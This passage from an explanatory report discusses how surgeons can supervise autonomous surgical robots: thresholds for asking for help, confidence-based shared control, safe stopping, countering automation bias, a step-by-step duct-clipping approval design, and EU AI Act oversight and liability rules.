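A robot can also ask for help when its software is unsure. The error model gives a rule for this if the software can estimate *p*, the chance that its next step is wrong. Asking the surgeon reduces errors on average when *pdc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*vh*, which means when:

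*p* > *vh*/(*dc* + *vh*)

This is the break-even error rate from the model, applied to a single step. With the surgeon in the worked example, the robot should ask whenever *p* is above about 0.7%. With surgeons who spot errors no better than the surgeons in the incision-overlay experiment did, the threshold is about 6%.

If the robot hands over the whole step every time it asks for help, the surgeon intervenes whether or not the robot was right, so *d* and *v* are both 1. The threshold then rises to *h*/(*c* + *h*), or 10% in the worked example. So a robot should ask a quick question much more readily than it hands over a step.

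The rule also supports having the surgeon approve every irreversible act. If a wrong cut is 100 times as bad as an error the surgeon might add, the threshold becomes *vh*/(100 × *dc* + *vh*). With *vh* = 0.005 and *dc* = 0.72, as in the worked example, the threshold falls from 0.7% to about 0.007%. Few robots could justify being that certain about a duct, so in practice the robot should ask before every cut.

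All of this depends on whether *p* is accurate. About one in 100 of the steps that the software rates at 1% risk should be wrong. A robot trained on healthy organs may give the same low figure for an inflamed one, where its real error rate is much higher.

### Control that follows confidence

Confidence-based control goes further than asking by reducing the robot's share of control as its estimated reliability falls. In Maryland Today's *Tag Team Robot Surgery*, Krieger describes it as giving control to whichever can do the next step better, the surgeon or the robot, with the human always in ultimate control.

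The surgeon and the robot can also steer together. *Confidence-Based Robotically-Assisted Surgery System* (2021), a patent, describes a system in which an operator and the software generate commands for a cutting tool at the same time. The system uses models of the operator's errors and the robot's errors to decide how much each should count. A simple version of such a rule is:

tool's movement = *w* × robot's command + (1 − *w*) × operator's command

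If the robot and the operator make independent errors with no consistent bias, the best weight for the robot is *w* = *s*²/(*r*² + *s*²), where *r* is the robot's typical error and *s* is the operator's. If the operator's typical error is 2 mm, a robot with a clear view and a typical error of 1 mm gets a weight of 0.8. If blood then covers the line and the robot's error grows to 4 mm, its weight falls to 0.2 and the operator does most of the steering.

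*A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018) reports a test of this kind of control on cutting a pattern in pig fat while blood hid part of it. Compared with manual control, shared control improved accuracy by 6.4% and cut the operator's working time to 44%. This shows that the robot helped the operator, but supporting the claim about supervision would require evidence that the operator helped the robot.

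A 2021 experiment by the same group on artificial vaginal tissue did compare the robot with and without help. STAR sewed by itself when its software reported high confidence, and otherwise prompted the operator to check whether the needle's position needed adjusting. The software's predictions of whether a stitch would succeed were correct 94.7% of the time. The robot placed 85.4% of stitches accurately on its own, and 98.1% with human intervention in 25% of stitches.

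The error rate therefore fell from 14.6% to 1.9%, a reduction of 87%. This is some of the best evidence that a person can correct a surgical robot's errors when the robot requests help at the right moments. About ten of every 25 interventions were probably unneeded, since only 14.6% of stitches failed without help, but they seem to have done little harm. However, the errors were misplaced needles, and the robot did not have to decide which tissue to sew.

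Cho et al. describe a 2024 system for drilling screw holes in the spine in which shared control also outperformed both full robot control and full human control. The system combined a display overlaid on the surgeon's view, force feedback through the controls, and software that modelled where the surgeon was looking. Because it used several aids at once, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the surgeon's judgement.

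Blending the robot's and the surgeon's commands works for steering along a line, but not for choosing a duct. If the robot aims at one duct and the surgeon at another, averaging their commands puts the clip between the two. The robot has to stop and let the surgeon make such a choice. Confidence-based control also doesn't help when the robot is confident and wrong, which is when a decision error is most dangerous.

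### Correcting and stopping

STAR's operator usually corrected a stitch by shifting it a few millimetres on the screen. This is quick and precise, but it only works when the robot has chosen the right target. A surgeon who sees the robot heading for the common duct needs a way to reject the target.

Spoken instructions can do that, and SRT-H already accepts them. *Strategy-Supervised Autonomous Laparoscopic Camera Control via Event-Driven Graph Mining* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera robot that the surgeon can speak to when the image alone doesn't make clear what the surgeon wants. Software limits keep the movement safe, and the surgeon can override the robot. In tests on silicone models and pig tissue, the robot kept its view about 35% better centred than junior surgeons did, with 62% less shaking, although these figures don't isolate the effect of speech. Speech suits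 camera movement because a misunderstanding does little damage. When the robot has scissors around a duct, a stop pedal would be faster and less ambiguous than speech.

The safest way to stop the robot also depends on the step of the operation. A robot that freezes with an electrically heated hook against the bowel may keep burning the tissue, so the stop has to cut the current as well. A gripper that is holding the liver out of the way should usually keep holding it. If the needle is halfway through the tissue, the safest action may be to finish the stitch. Designers therefore have to define a safe state for each step and test that the robot reaches it.

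Some safety limits should work even if the surgeon doesn't notice a problem. Kam and colleagues' robot stops its workflow if any software module reports an error, and never pulls the thread with more than 2 newtons of force. Cho et al. describe virtual boundaries that keep instruments away from critical structures, but these boundaries will be in the wrong place if the robot's map is not accurately aligned with the patient.

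### Enough time to take over

The time a surgeon needs to take over sets a limit on the robot's speed:

maximum speed = distance to the nearest harm / time needed to take over

The kidney robot's supervisor had about three seconds to react to a bad cut. A supervisor who reacted as fast as the average driver does after a warning would only just stop the robot in time, and a surgeon who has to notice the error without a warning could easily take longer. To allow five seconds, the robot would have to slow down from 2 to 1.2 mm a second. It would often be simpler for the robot to pause before the dangerous part and wait for the surgeon.

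When the surgeon takes over, the screen should show which step the robot was doing, what it was about to do next, what each instrument is holding, and how hard it is pulling. The controls should match the positions of the instruments before they respond, so that the instruments don't jump. It should also be clear who controls each arm, because a surgeon who thinks the robot is still holding the gallbladder may let it drop.

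### What surgeons can check

Cho et al. divide a surgeon's checks into those on what the robot senses, what it plans and how it moves. They argue that engineers have worked much harder on autonomy than on helping surgeons check it, even though surgeons remain responsible for the result.

Sensing may be the hardest part to check. Before a robot can follow a plan made on a scan, its software must align the scan with the patient. Cho et al. write that current robots typically carry out the plan without an independent check of that alignment. A surgeon could therefore approve a correct plan that the robot then carries out in the wrong place.

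Neither software nor people have been very good at catching alignment errors. One automatic method for checking how X-ray images line up with a three-dimensional scan failed in more than 6% of cases, even in the application its developers built it for. In Cho and colleagues' study of robotic spine surgery, people using various displays could tell larger alignment errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough for reliable checking. A similar study on the pelvis had the same result. Adding a better picture to the approval screen may therefore not be enough for the surgeon to catch these errors reliably.

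A more promising approach is to show the surgeon where the alignment is uncertain. Cho et al. cite work that maps how confidence varies across the operating area, so a surgeon could see that the robot's map is good near the bone surface but poor near a nerve. They also propose passing this uncertainty to later stages, so that the robot automatically moves more cautiously when its map is doubtful. Another idea is to run the planned movement in a simulation of the patient first, so that the surgeon can see a mistake before it happens. Cho et al. caution that laboratory results may not hold in an operating room, because people behave differently when they think more is at stake.

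### Ways to counter automation bias

In the gallbladder experiment, surgeons accepted about 61% of the wrong overlays. One possible remedy is to have the surgeon commit to a judgement before seeing the robot's. The surgeon then has to look at the anatomy without a suggestion on the screen, and any disagreement is a reason to doubt both judgements.

Suppose the robot and the surgeon each choose the wrong duct in one operation in 200. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in only one operation in 40,000. They will disagree in about one in 100, and the surgeon can then dissect further or take an X-ray. With "high dependence" as THERP defines it, both will be wrong in about one in 400, so the check would prevent only about half of the robot's errors. Having the surgeon choose first can stop the robot's suggestion from influencing that choice, but it can't help if the patient's anatomy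 misleads them both.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which pathologists and ultrasound operators also gave their own judgements without seeing the software's output. Those experiments weren't designed to compare people who committed to a judgement first with people who didn't, so they can't show whether committing first helped. It might even do harm, because a surgeon who has marked the wrong duct may defend that choice when the robot is right.

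A second remedy is to test supervisors with planted errors. Airports do this by occasionally adding a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a bag, which keeps screeners used to finding something and shows who is missing threats. The gallbladder experiment measured how well surgeons detect planted errors, but that does not show whether regular practice with them makes surgeons better at supervising a robot. Planting errors during a real operation would be reckless unless the instruments were locked, so the obvious place to do it is a simulator.

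Telling people about automation bias is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. In the randomised trial, faulty AI suggestions misled the doctors even though they had been trained in AI.

### A robot about to clip a duct

These ideas can be combined in one example. Suppose that a robot is about to put the first clip on the tube its software has labelled as the cystic duct. Before clipping, surgeons normally clear away tissue until they can see that only two structures enter the gallbladder and that its lower part is free of the liver. They call this the critical view of safety. A hypothetical system could then work like this:

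1. The robot stops with the clip applier open and 10 mm from the tube. The screen shows the live image without any labels.
2. The system asks the surgeon to mark the cystic duct and the common duct, or to answer "can't tell". The surgeon can move the camera and the tissue first.
3. The screen then shows the software's labels, its confidence in them, and any areas hidden from the camera.
4. If the labels match and the surgeon confirms the critical view, the surgeon can approve one clip. If they differ, or if either side is unsure, approval stays locked until the surgeon has dissected further, taken an X-ray or asked a colleague. The surgeon can also take over.
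5. The robot takes a new image. If the tube has moved too far, the approval lapses.
6. The robot approaches at 2 mm a second, which gives the surgeon five seconds to stop it. It then pauses with the jaws around the tube but still open, and the surgeon checks that nothing else is between them before allowing the clip to close.
7. After the last clip on that tube, the system asks again before the cut, with a fresh image.

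If each of the eight approvals took 30 seconds, the checks would add four minutes to the operation. That delay seems reasonable to protect the common duct, though a hospital might shorten the checks for the second and third clips on the same tube.

The system should record the images, the surgeon's marks, the software's labels and confidence, the time taken and the final decision. Other surgeons could later label the ducts without knowing who had chosen what. Researchers could then calculate the detection rate and the rate of unneeded interventions from real operations. They would also know what the robot was about to do whenever a surgeon stopped it, which hospital records don't show.

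Recording also has drawbacks. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) warns that continuous recording and evaluation could discourage teams from taking on high-risk cases. A surgeon might also hesitate to overrule the robot if a lawyer could later use the record. Hospitals could reduce that hesitation by treating unneeded pauses as normal.

### Training people to supervise

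Supervisors need operating skill, but as the tunnel experiment suggested, they also have to learn how a particular robot fails. Training could include recordings of the robot's real failures, errors planted at a realistically low rate, and practice taking over in the middle of a stitch or a cut. Supervisors should also keep operating by hand, because someone who hasn't clipped a duct for two years may struggle to do it at short notice.

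The rest of the team needs training too. *Evolving surgical teams* expects nurses to supervise assisting robots, and engineers and data specialists to join the team. It also warns that AI may leave people unsure who is in charge. A nurse who notices that the robot has gone to the wrong tube should know how to stop it without first persuading the surgeon.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits, monitor it, detect unexpected behaviour, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The text reproduced by activeMind.legal calls for a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state".

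These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026 and, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), delayed the start date for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Manufacturers had lobbied for these devices to be regulated only under medical-device law. Lawmakers refused, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, so AI devices that need an outside body's assessment remain high-risk. A robot that chooses which duct to clip would almost certainly be one of them.

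The details could still change, because the amended law lets the European Commission limit duties that device law already covers equally well. The Commission has also proposed a revision under which device law would take over most of the AI Act's role in regulating medical devices. Hogan Lovells expects much of the Act's substance to survive that revision, since the Commission could write requirements such as human oversight into the device rules. Gilbert, an expert interviewed by Medical Device Network, says that Article 14's requirements are needed for medical devices and shouldn't be left unresolved.

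Manufacturers also have little technical guidance on what counts as adequate oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one harmonised standard as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. A manufacturer that meets a harmonised standard is legally presumed to have complied.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises the law for asking providers to enable awareness of the bias without adequately addressing its causes in a system's design and setting. The criticism seems right for surgery, where a warning in the manual could make a surgeon aware of automation bias but wouldn't give them more time to stop the scissors. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who says too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

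Cho et al. write that the US FDA has begun to require transparency and human oversight provisions for AI-enabled medical devices. The agency's clearances of existing robots already rely on a surgeon to review what the machine will do. The US trial of TSolution One measured complications and alignment, which suited a robot that follows an approved plan. For a robot that makes its own choices, regulators would also need to know how many of its wrong choices a typical surgeon catches.

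The international standard IEC 80601-2-77 covers the basic safety of robotically assisted surgical equipment. A robot that meets this standard can still clip the wrong duct, so manufacturers also need to test the surgeon and robot together.

### Who answers for a mistake

Cho et al. write that humans keep legal and ethical responsibility however much the technology does. HLC's *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices* explains that the AI Act gives the "deployer" its own legal duties, and that in a hospital the deployer is the institution, not the individual doctor. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* adds that hospitals must inform their staff about the oversight requirements. Who compensates an injured patient depends instead on each country's liability law.

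The main objection to this arrangement is that a supervisor can be blamed for something they couldn't control. STAR's needle passes through the bowel in half a second, so it would be unreasonable to blame an operator for not stopping it midway. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the problem gets worse as systems improve, because people trust them more, and that Article 14 doesn't seriously address this.

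Assigning responsibility action by action would be fairer than assigning it by the robot's level of autonomy. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) recommends universal standards for levels of autonomy so that the law can allocate responsibility more clearly, but writers already use "level 3" to mean different things, and a robot can change levels within one operation. Under an action-by-action division, the surgeon could answer for approving the placement of a clip when the image was clear and there was time to think, the manufacturer for what the robot does faster than a person can react, and the hospital for training and staffing. A record of each approval would make this division possible.

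### Whether the surgeon should keep the final decision

Many surgeons want to keep that decision. Chekan (2025) argues in *Beyond Automation* that the future lies in giving surgeons better tools, not in removing them from the loop. He is a surgeon but also an executive at the robot maker Asensus Surgical, so he has a commercial interest in that future. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, a viewpoint published by the American College of Surgeons, Jacobs (2026) lists autonomous gallbladder removal among the changes transforming surgery. *Evolving surgical teams* predicts that surgeons will continue to lead operations, supervising and making the high-level decisions.

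Surgeons can hold these positions and still want help from AI. In *Robotic vs laparoscopic surgery at the operational level* (2025), 20 of 55 surgeons ranked AI-assisted navigation or guidance as the new robot function they most wanted. Guidance leaves the decision with the surgeon, who will have to explain the result to the patient. A surgeon can also consider information the robot may not have, such as what the patient said before the operation.

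The case for giving surgeons the final say is weaker if it assumes that they decide well. *Surgeon biases and mental shortcuts risk patient safety* (Stanton, 2025) describes a review of 21 studies that identified 38 biases and mental shortcuts among operating surgeons and linked such biases to complications and deaths. *Evolving surgical teams* also notes that surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-maker can cause catastrophes by ignoring colleagues' concerns.

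Engineers tend to expect supervision to loosen as robots prove reliable. Decker, one of STAR's developers, told Strickland that surgeons would watch closely at critical moments and that he doubted they would be comfortable taking a coffee break while the robot worked. Periop Leader (2025) describes STAR's ability to adapt its plans as a step towards systems that may eventually manage whole procedures and help where surgeons are scarce. For a patient with no access to a surgeon, the alternative to a lightly supervised robot may be no operation.

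The two sides disagree less about the next few years. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* argues that the question is now where autonomy is safely useful. It suggests starting with moving the camera and holding tissue out of the way, since automating these tasks relieves surgeons of routine work without replacing their judgement. Hospitals could then loosen supervision for one kind of action at a time, based on the robot's record. If reviewers found no wrong duct among 2,000 consecutive logged choices, the 95% upper bound on the robot's error rate would be about 0.15%. Even then, a hospital should drop the surgeon's check only if the same records showed that the check caused more harm than it prevented, and only for patients like those in the records.
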